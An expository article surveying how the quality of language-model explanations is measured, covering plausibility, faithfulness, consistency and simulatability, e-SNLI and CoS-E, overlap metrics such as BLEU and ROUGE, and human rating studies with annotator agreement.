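# Measuring the Quality of Natural Language Explanations Generated by Language Models

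## Natural language explanations and the properties they are judged by

A natural language explanation (NLE) is a free-text statement of why a model gave a particular answer. For example, a fact-checking system that rejects a claim may add a sentence about the evidence against it, and a chatbot that picks one of four options may give its reasons. Older techniques highlight the input words that most influenced the answer. An NLE can also contain information that the input lacks, as Sun notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Researchers call an NLE a self-explanation when the model that gave the answer also wrote the explanation.

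Natural language explanations are meant to help a doctor, a judge or a patient decide whether to rely on a model's answer. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that covers much of the early work, Camburu (2020) gives the standard warning that an explanation can contain a correct argument for the answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Quality therefore consists of several properties, and a good score on one may not help predict scores on the others.

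### Ways of producing an explanation

Early systems learned to explain from examples that people had written, and their designers had to decide whether the answer or the explanation came first. In a predict-then-explain model the answer comes first, and the model then writes an explanation with both the input and its own answer in view. With x for the input, ŷ for the answer and z for the explanation, Sun writes this as

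ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ),

where "~" means that the model draws the item on the left from the probability distribution on the right. An explain-then-predict model reverses the order:

z ~ p(z | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, z).

A single network can also learn to generate the two together.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compared answering first with explaining first on a sentence-labelling task described below. The answer-first model chose the right label 83.96% of the time, and the best explanation-first model 81.71%. The researchers also graded explanations for the first 100 test items by hand. Among items the model had labelled correctly, they scored 34.68% of the answer-first model's explanations as correct, against 64.27% for the explanation-first model. The order was probably not the only cause of this gap. The explanation-first model also had an attention mechanism,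 which lets a network look back at individual input words as it writes, and without it the figure was 49.8%. The researchers had also tuned the answer-first model for label accuracy alone.

In *Explain Yourself!*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) call explaining before answering "reasoning" and explaining after answering "rationalization". They argue that an explanation written once the answer is known cannot count as the reasoning behind that answer.

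Current large language models need no special training to explain their answers. A user can ask for reasons after the answer, which yields a post-hoc explanation, or ask the model to work step by step before answering, which yields a chain of thought. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the explanation-first models of 2018 already worked in the chain-of-thought style.

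Explaining before answering does not guarantee an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. In the 2018 design, the network that chose the label saw only the explanation, but the design does not show what drove the explanation itself. In the general formula above, the answer depends on x as well as z, so a model can write out a chain of thought and then answer from the question anyway. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes a similar gap for explanations that follow the answer, where some features of the input may drive the answer while quite different ones drive the explanation.

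### Natural language inference, e-SNLI and CoS-E

Much research on NLEs uses a task called natural language inference. The model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected the SNLI corpus of 570,152 such pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Their instructions used the example "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that premise, "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and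 "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true (contradiction). The last pair is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same scene, so the researchers tied each pair to a single photograph.

The e-SNLI dataset adds human explanations to these roughly 570,000 pairs. Camburu and colleagues gave workers the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, had them highlight the words that mattered, and then asked for an explanation that used those words. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", a worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three. The researchers told workers to prefer explanations that make sense without the two sentences, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." In a random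 sample of 1,000, they found an error rate of 9.62%, rising to 19.55% for entailment pairs, where workers often justified only one part of the hypothesis.

CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which Rajani and colleagues collected, does the same for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The first version has 7,610 training and 950 development questions with three options each, and a later, larger version has five options. Only one worker explained each question, and Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations remained noisy after their checks. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) quote one that is just "being able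 to use", written for a question about when people buy more products, where the correct answer was "economic boom".

In both datasets, the writers knew the correct answer and explained why it was correct, without reference to any model. A reference explanation (the human-written text with which researchers compare a generated one) therefore shows how a person would justify the answer, but does not show why any particular model chose it.

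### Four properties and one example

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating two properties that earlier papers often conflated. **Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to people, and **faithfulness** is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

In the example of the dogs in the field, suppose a model labels "There are animals outdoors" as entailment and explains, "A dog is an animal." This explanation is plausible because most readers would accept it, though a strict reader might want it to add that fields are outdoors.

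Whether the explanation is faithful depends on how the model chose its label. Camburu and colleagues report a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that certain words in SNLI hypotheses tend to indicate the label. "Animal" and "outdoors" appear mostly in entailment pairs, and "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly in contradictions. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right, compared with about a third for guessing. So the model may have labelled the pair from the words "animals" and "outdoors" alone. In that case, "A dog is an animal" is plausible but unfaithful, because the model did not use the mention of dogs to choose the label.

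Suppose the same model had instead produced "The hypothesis contains the words 'animals' and 'outdoors'." That explanation would be faithful, but almost any reader would reject it as a bad reason, because the presence of two words in the hypothesis cannot show that the premise makes it true. Yet somebody deciding whether to rely on the model would learn far more from it than from the first explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

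**Consistency** is the absence of contradiction between a model's explanation for one input and its explanations or answers for related inputs. For example, suppose a model is given the same premise with two further hypotheses. For "Animals are running on grass" it answers entailment, explaining that "A dog is an animal, and a field is grass." For "There are animals on the grass" it answers neutral, explaining that "A dog is an animal, but a field is not necessarily grass." A reader who saw either explanation alone would probably accept it, and the contradiction becomes apparent only when a person or an automatic search compares the two. Other contradictions are easier to spot because one of the statements is plainly false on its own. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) gives "A dog cannot be an animal" as the contradictory counterpart of "A dog is an animal".

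Inconsistent explanations are evidence of a fault, but they don't show whether the fault is in the explanations or in the model's decision process. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019), which presents a search for such inconsistencies, gives an example with questions about a picture. Asked whether the picture contains an animal, a model answers yes, "Because there is a dog in the image." Asked whether it contains a husky, the model answers no, "Because there is no dog in the image." One of the explanations may misdescribe the model's decision. Or the model may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other, in which case both explanations are faithful and the decision process is at fault. Consistent explanations can also be unfaithful. If a model labels by keywords but always explains itself with "A dog is an animal",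 its explanations are unfaithful every time even though they are perfectly consistent.

**Simulatability** is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. The observer may be a person or, as in most of the experiments by Hase and colleagues, another model. A reader who trusts "A dog is an animal" would expect the model to drop the entailment label if the premise became "Two kites are flying over a field." That prediction would be wrong, because the hypothesis has not changed and the keyword model would keep the label. A reader who used the unconvincing explanation about the two words would have predicted correctly.

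This makes simulatability look close to faithfulness. Following earlier work by Chen and colleagues, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language model. The two can still differ, because an explanation that restates the answer lets the observer predict that answer without learning the reason for it, a problem known as label leakage.

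Helping people make better decisions is even less closely related to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the highlights would misrepresent how the system reached every answer.

### Why faithfulness has no answer key

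Researchers can check labels against an answer key and assess plausibility by asking people what convinces them, but neither method works for faithfulness. Raters who try to judge faithfulness end up judging plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand that reasoning and would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to score against.

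A small study in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) shows how insensitive plausibility ratings may be. The researchers trained models so that the input words that influence the answer would better match those that influence the explanation. Three annotators then rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a 3-point scale. The original models averaged 2.92 and the retrained ones 2.88, so close to the maximum that the ratings could hardly have shown an improvement. The researchers ran the study only to check that the training had not harmed readability, and did not expect it to show an improvement.

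What remains is to test for consequences that faithfulness ought to have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests of their time:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

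Each assumption replaces a question that observation cannot answer with one that it can. For example, if an explanation marks certain words as important, the third assumption implies that deleting them should change the answer. But a test is reliable only if its assumption holds, and Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the third. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the assumptions fail for large language models, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs.

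Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more basic objection. Most existing tests edit an input and compare outputs, so they measure whether the outputs agree with each other without examining the computation that the explanation is supposed to describe. They argue that this self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The husky example suggests that it may not even be necessary, at least where consistency means agreement between explanations for different questions. Anthropic also wrote in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

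Jacovi and Goldberg called for graded measures that would show when an explanation is faithful enough to use for a given model, task or kind of input. Although failing a test is usually more informative than passing one, they thought that finding more failures would not advance the field much. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so some input will always expose a difference between the two.

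Current measures differ mainly in what they take as input, and the input largely determines which property a measure assesses.

| Family of measures | What it takes as input | Property it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference explanations | The model's explanation and one or more human-written ones | Plausibility |
| Ratings by people or by language models | The input, the answer and the explanation | Plausibility |
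| Inconsistency search | A model to query repeatedly, with one part of the input fixed and another part changing | Consistency |
| Prediction by an observer | The explanation, and the model's actual outputs to check the predictions against | Simulatability |
| Tests that edit the input or the chain of thought | The model's outputs before and after the edit | Faithfulness, indirectly |
| Comparison of input contributions | Estimates of how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation | Faithfulness, indirectly |

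## What reading examples can and cannot show

The simplest way to judge explanations is qualitative-only assessment. A researcher runs the model, reads some of its explanations and prints a few selected examples in the paper, without describing the sample or reporting a score or error rate.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) calls example explanations "anecdotal evidence". It reviewed 312 papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, each of which introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. Anecdotal evidence was the only evaluation in 33% of the papers, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the field the method was meant for. Over the period, the share of papers relying on anecdotal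 evidence alone fell, but the share with user studies stayed at about a fifth.

These figures cover explainable AI in general, where the most common explanations are scores for the importance of each part of the input. They may also understate how much researchers measured, because Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices. But most of the papers that reported numbers covered only one or two of the twelve properties on their list, and one of the two measured most often was "coherence", their name for plausibility.

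*Unifying VXAI*, a later review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), found 362 publications that had each proposed an automatic metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Researchers had applied only two of these groups to natural language explanations, one of which checks whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues think another 15 could be adapted, though they found no published attempts. They also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Their count excludes evaluation by human participants, so it understates the options for assessing text.

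### Selected examples and missing denominators

Printed examples are a selection, and even a poor system produces enough good explanations to fill a page. The answer-first e-SNLI model described earlier gave a correct explanation for only about a third of the items it labelled correctly. If that rate held across the 9,824 pairs in the test set, its designers would have had nearly 2,900 correct explanations to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues note that developers who inspect their own system are prone to confirmation bias, so they could choose unrepresentative examples without being dishonest. Critics can likewise fill a page with absurd explanations from a system that rarely produces them.

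Examples also lack a denominator. "We found no bad explanations" means little unless the researcher states how many explanations they read, and even then the number is often too small to support much. Suppose a model gives a bad explanation at rate p, and a researcher reads n explanations drawn at random. The chance that all n are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean reading leaves open at 95% confidence:

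p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model gives bad explanations for about 5.8% of inputs, or one in 17, someone who reads 50 of its explanations will still find no bad ones about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence requires reading 299 explanations and finding no bad ones.

This calculation assumes that the researcher drew the cases at random and recognised every bad explanation. The second assumption is doubtful even for careful readers.

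### Fluent explanations and wrong answers

A reader who inspects an explanation can judge only whether it looks plausible. Nauta and colleagues describe an example from image recognition, due to Adebayo and colleagues. Some methods highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a model to its answer, but the highlights can look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any information about the model. A viewer may accept the outline of a bird as an explanation because it looks like a good reason for answering "bird". An odd-looking explanation is also hard to interpret, because either the model or the explanation method could be at fault.

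Fluency is a further problem with text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people each answer eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and another AI system. Each question had two possible answers and was chosen because most people in a pilot study had got it wrong. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources.

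When responses had no links, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer on a 7-point scale. Explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong answers, so the ratings did not distinguish the two. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer also reduced the share of participants who wrote a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

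The questions probably made the results worse than usual, since participants found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones even without explanations. The study also examined whether Theta's answers were correct, not whether its explanations were faithful. However, people who cannot tell a good argument for a right answer from a good argument for a wrong one are unlikely to be better at judging how a model reached its answer, which is even harder to see.

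*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The researchers recruited high school graduates who knew some science and mathematics but would struggle with the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering, and another saw a summary of the trace. A third group saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by a second model, and a fourth saw that model's arguments both for and against the answer.

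| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The right-hand column is derived from the accuracy and recall figures that Palod and colleagues report. Their data only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Both kinds of text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points, but raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 2 to 5 points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the smaller increase could easily be chance. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong,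 was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%. So the explanations seem to have given participants some useful information.

Still, people who read a one-sided argument accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and only the group that saw both sides accepted fewer than half. Explanations in a paper are usually one-sided, so a reader who wants counterarguments has to think of them.

### Contradictions within and between explanations

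Some faults can be seen by reading a single explanation. Among the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers, three happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. With no explanation, they agreed with it about 73% of the time.

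This suggests that visible contradictions reduce reliance on wrong answers, but the evidence is limited. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, and all came from three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. About seven in ten responses still agreed with the wrong answer when the evidence against it was in the same short paragraph.

How alert people are may depend on what they believe about the system. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) built on this experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, a study with 604 participants, some of whom first watched a short video about language models. A video presenting the models as machines made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people with favourable attitudes towards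 AI rely on it too much.

Each contradiction in Kim and colleagues' experiment was within a single response. Somebody who reads explanations one at a time will miss contradictions between them, such as the earlier pair about whether a field is grass.

Putting outputs side by side helps readers check them against one another. Participants in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) did this with ten responses to the same prompt. Several treated agreement as a sign of reliability, though one thought that differing responses showed the model knew more facts.

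But the number of comparisons grows quickly. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n explanations, so ten explanations make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) used people's ratings of response pairs as a baseline for consistency metrics. With ten responses to each of 100 prompts, pairing responses only within the same prompt still produced 4,500 pairs.

### The manual scanning experiments

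In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues built an automated search for contradictory explanations from the explanation-first e-SNLI model with attention. They also tried to find contradictions by reading the model's explanations. An appendix describes three of these manual attempts, all of which failed.

In their first attempt, they read the model's explanations for the first 50 items in the SNLI test set. They found no contradictions, but noted that these items involved different concepts, which made contradictions less likely.

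They then grouped explanations by subject, choosing those that contained the words "woman", "snowboarding" or "prisoner". These choices gave the readers an advantage, because the automated search had already found contradictions about all three. For instance, given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the model had produced "Snowboarding is done outside" for one hypothesis and "Snowboarding is not done outside" for another. The results by hand were as follows:

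- **Woman:** 1,150 examples in the test set. The researchers read a random sample of 20 and found no contradictions.
- **Snowboarding:** 16 examples, with no contradictions among them.
- **Prisoner:** one example, which left nothing to compare it with.

The third attempt used a few hand-made hypotheses that Carmona and colleagues had earlier shown could confuse models about the label. Given the premise "A bird is above water" and the hypothesis "A swan is above water", the model explained, "Not all birds are a swan." When the researchers swapped the two animals, it explained, "A swan is a bird." These statements are compatible, and both are true. Swapping "child" and "toddler" in another pair also gave compatible explanations, "Not every child is a toddler" and "A toddler is a small child."

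Much of the failure comes from how few pairs a small sample contains. The 9,824 test items make about 48 million pairs, and the first 50 explanations contain only 1,225 of them, or roughly one in 39,000. If the test set contained 1,000 contradictory pairs, a random set of 50 explanations would contain 0.025 of them on average, and a reader would find none at least 97 times out of 100. Grouping explanations by subject improves the odds, but the 20 explanations about women still gave only 190 of some 660,000 possible pairs.

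The 5.8% limit calculated above does not apply to these pairs. Camburu and colleagues took the first 50 items rather than a random 50, and the 1,225 pairs are not independent because each explanation appears in 49 of them.

The snowboarding result has a different cause, since the researchers covered the whole group rather than a small sample. The contradiction appeared only when the automated search generated a new hypothesis and gave it to the model, so reading more of the model's snowboarding explanations for the original test set could not have revealed it.

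Camburu and colleagues did not think manual scanning would have been a proper baseline even if it had succeeded, because reading 50 explanations took them a significant amount of time and a reader is limited to inputs already in the dataset. They also concluded that the model does not produce inconsistent explanations frequently. This is compatible with the 540 distinct contradictory pairs their automated search found, since the search was designed to create inputs that cause contradictions. The scans are too small to give a useful estimate of how often the model contradicts itself. They do suggest that someone asking the model about unrelated scenes would seldom see a contradiction, while someone who kept questioning it about the same scene would be closer to the conditions of the search.

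### What reading is good for

Reading examples is enough to show that a fault exists. A single explanation stating that snowboarding is not done outside refutes the claim that the model never makes such errors. Researchers go wrong when they use such an example to suggest how common the fault is.

Researchers can also use reading and observation to decide what to measure. Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given first 2008 and then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, questioned it further and arrived at the right answer. The researchers stressed that this study was too small for statistical conclusions. They used it to identify explanations, inconsistencies and sources as features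 worth testing, and then ran the experiment with 308 people. They also found the three self-contradictory explanations by reading, comparing every pair of statements within each response. This was feasible because the responses were under 180 words and needed no specialist knowledge.

Automatic metrics need this kind of checking because they can fail in ways the score does not reveal. Dembinsky and colleagues describe tests that delete part of an input to see whether it mattered. If another part contains the same information, the model's answer may stay the same even though the model was using the deleted part. They also warn that a metric may stop being reliable once developers optimise for it, and that automatic scores cannot replace human assessment of whether an explanation helps in practice.

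Camburu and colleagues corrected their count of contradictions by reading examples. Their search could inflate the count by generating hypotheses that no person would write, so they read 100 of the distinct contradictory pairs, chosen at random. They judged 82% of the generated hypotheses realistic. Many of the rest repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." They then reduced their estimate of distinct contradictions by 18%. Because they chose the pairs at random and stated how many they read, readers can calculate that the true share of realistic hypotheses probably lies between about 73% and 88%.

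## Comparison with human-written explanations and ratings by people

The cheapest way to score thousands of explanations is to have a program compare each one with a reference explanation. The usual metrics are BLEU and METEOR, borrowed from machine translation, and ROUGE, borrowed from text summarisation. The main alternative is to ask people to rate the explanations. This needs no reference, but it costs more, and careless raters can make the results worthless.

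### Measuring similarity to a reference

ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share. If the generated explanation has g words, the reference has r words and they share m, then precision is m/g and recall is m/r. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2m / (g + r).

Suppose the reference is "a dog is an animal".

| Generated explanation | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
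| a dog is not an animal | 5 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0.91 |
| every dog belongs to the animal kingdom | 2 | 2/7 | 2/5 | 0.33 |

The first explanation contradicts the reference but scores close to the maximum of 1 because it differs by only one word. The second is correct but scores low because it is worded differently. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, gives 0.67 and 0. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps, gives 0.91 and 0.33 again.

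BLEU measures precision for runs of n consecutive words, usually for every n from 1 to 4. It takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP), which lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

If only one- and two-word runs are counted, the false explanation scores √(5/6 × 3/5), or about 0.71. The correct one scores 0 because it shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference. Researchers usually pool the counts over the test set, so one explanation without matches does not reduce the overall score to zero.

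METEOR matches individual words in the two texts, including synonyms and words with the same stem. When there are several references, it keeps the best score. BERTScore replaces exact matching with a comparison of embeddings. The language model BERT turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. For each word in one text, BERTScore finds the word in the other text with the most similar embedding, then averages these similarities into precision, recall and F1. This gives some credit for paraphrase, but "not" is still only one of the six words being compared. BLEURT uses a version of BERT trained to predict human judgements of text.

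BLEU scores from different papers may not be comparable. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) calculated a BLEU score of 29.01 for the e-SNLI explanations of the model WT5-11B. Its developers had reported 33.7 using a different implementation of the metric.

A reference is also only one of several good explanations. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for models that explain their answers about images, gives the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" One explanation may point to her smile and another to a goal by her team. Both can justify the answer "yes", though they have little in common. The same happens in e-SNLI, where one premise describes a man playing the accordion while happy people pass by, and the hypothesis describes him miming while angry people glare at him. One model in the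 study by Schuff, Yang and colleagues explained the contradiction with "Happy people are not angry people." Another wrote that the man could not play and mime at the same time. Either reason is enough, but an overlap metric will give a higher score to whichever shares more words with the reference.

Human-written reference explanations have faults too. Kayser and colleagues asked people whether the human-written explanations in three image datasets justified the answers. Between 9% and 17% of the ratings were negative, and only 51% to 66% were an unqualified yes. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, cites evidence that human-written explanations in several datasets omit some of the information a reader needs to reach the answer.

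Some researchers have therefore tried scoring without a reference. *Tell Me Why* (2024), a paper on fact-checking public health claims, describes ROUGE as poorly suited to explanations that reword their source. It adds scores from natural language inference models, which can check directly for contradictions.

### How closely the metrics follow human judgement

A metric could still be useful if people usually rated the explanations that score higher on it as better. Researchers often test this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the metric's ranking of the explanations matches the raters' ranking and about 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

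Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how the probability of one event depends on others. Other participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. BERTScore and BLEURT followed the ratings more closely than BLEU and ROUGE did. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) report in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that the best of the 11 metrics had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the ratings. The two human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82, though this figure may be inflated because the same participants gave both. Clinciu and colleagues had also removed explanations on which raters were almost evenly split, which made the test slightly easier for the metrics than it would be in practice.

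Kayser and colleagues ran a larger test with 3,566 model-generated explanations for the three image datasets. VQA-X has fairly simple questions about pictures, e-SNLI-VE replaces the premises of e-SNLI with photographs, and VCR requires common-sense inferences about film stills. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings for five of their ten metrics.

| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
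|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

The best overall correlation, 0.293, means the metric accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how people ranked the explanations. On VCR, the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE-L were too small to distinguish from chance. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to make the same point. Noise in the ratings probably lowered all of these correlations somewhat, since no metric can predict the arbitrary part of a rater's choice.

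Large differences between models in automatic scores can also fail to appear in human ratings. Schuff, Yang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations from models whose BLEU scores on e-SNLI ranged from 18.84 to 29.01. The ratings for correctness, use of common sense and grammar did not reflect these differences.

How well automatic metrics agree with human ratings depends partly on what the raters judge. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with human votes on the grammar of explanations for common-sense questions, but poorly with votes on whether the explanations were sufficient and concise. Grammar is the least useful of these for deciding whether to accept an explanation, and current models seldom make grammatical errors.

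Newer results from neighbouring tasks are mixed. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic language models, found very poor correlations between human judgements and both BLEU and ROUGE. BERTScore's average correlation was higher but still low. By contrast, *BenGER* (2026) compared ROUGE with the average grade that human reviewers gave to 45 solutions to German legal problems, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.68 (calculated from the scores themselves instead of their ranks). *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations from the Greek physician Galen, reports correlations of 0.75 for BERTScore and 0.34 for ROUGE-L. Yet some translations that people gave near-perfect scores of 96 to 98 had BLEU scores between 9% and 18%.

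The Galen study also gives a reason for caution about the high figures, since the correlation depends on how widely the texts vary in quality. If a test set includes a few very bad outputs, a metric can achieve a high correlation just by ranking those last. If all the outputs are reasonably good, as is usual when researchers compare strong models, the metric has to make much finer distinctions. A correlation measured in the first setting is therefore a poor predictor of the correlation in the second.

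### The e-ViL score

Before *e-ViL*, researchers who collected human ratings had asked different questions and calculated their scores in different ways, so nobody could compare the results. Kayser and colleagues proposed a standard procedure. An annotator first answers the question about the image, and the researchers discard the rating if that answer is wrong. The annotator then sees a generated explanation and a human-written one, without knowing which is which, and says whether each justifies the answer. The four possible responses have fixed values:

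| Response | Value |
|---|---|
| No | 0 |
| Weak no | 1/3 |
| Weak yes | 2/3 |
| Yes | 1 |

Three annotators rate each explanation, and its score is the average of their ratings. A model's e-ViL score is the average across all its sampled explanations. The best model in the original benchmark scored 0.685, and even the human-written explanations scored only 0.793 out of 1.

The original benchmark scores only explanations for answers that the model got right. A model could therefore do well by explaining a few easy answers, so Kayser and colleagues also report an overall score, which multiplies the explanation score by the model's score on the task. On VCR, for example, their best model answered 69.8% of questions correctly and scored 65.1 out of 100 for its explanations, for an overall score of 45.5.

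Averaging hides disagreement among the annotators. An explanation scores 2/3 if all three choose "weak yes", but also if two choose "yes" and one chooses "no". The first is probably a mediocre explanation, while the second may be a good one with a fault that only one person noticed. Using these values also means assuming that the step from "weak no" to "weak yes" equals the step from "weak yes" to "yes".

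In other studies, people compare explanations. *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (2022) had three annotators choose the better of two explanations for each of 100 random test items. Sun asked 12 participants to rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, once for overall quality and once for each of four narrower criteria, such as whether the explanation covered all the important points in the evidence. Comparisons spare annotators from deciding what counts as a "weak yes", but they produce only a ranking, so the top explanation may still be bad.

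### Agreement between annotators

Jang and colleagues adapted the e-ViL procedure to e-SNLI and CoS-E. They sampled 200 explanations from each model and had three English-speaking crowd workers rate each one. Although all the workers had more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 98%, many ticked "yes" in most cases without much thought.

The problem was visible in Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several annotators that corrects for chance:

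κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who gave the same response to an item, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the proportion of pairs expected to match if annotators chose at random but used each response as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement at chance level gives κ = 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one response dominates. If annotators choose between two options and pick "yes" 90% of the time, two of them would agree by chance in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If they actually agree in 83% of cases, κ is only 0.01/0.18, or about 0.06. Jang and colleagues first obtained a κ of 0.06 on CoS-E. On e-SNLI, they obtained 0.35.

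The researchers responded by hiding two trusted examples at random positions in each batch of ten, one clearly good explanation and one clearly bad one. They threw out the whole batch if the annotator got either wrong, although they accepted "weak yes" for "yes" and "weak no" for "no". They repeated the process until they were rejecting fewer than 15% of batches. Kappa rose from 0.06 to 0.34 on CoS-E and from 0.35 to 0.46 on e-SNLI.

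Without this check, the CoS-E ratings would have been close to useless, and the average score alone would not have revealed the problem. The final values still show plenty of disagreement. Trusted examples catch annotators who do not read the explanations, but they are deliberately obvious, so they cannot show whether an annotator rated the difficult ones carefully.

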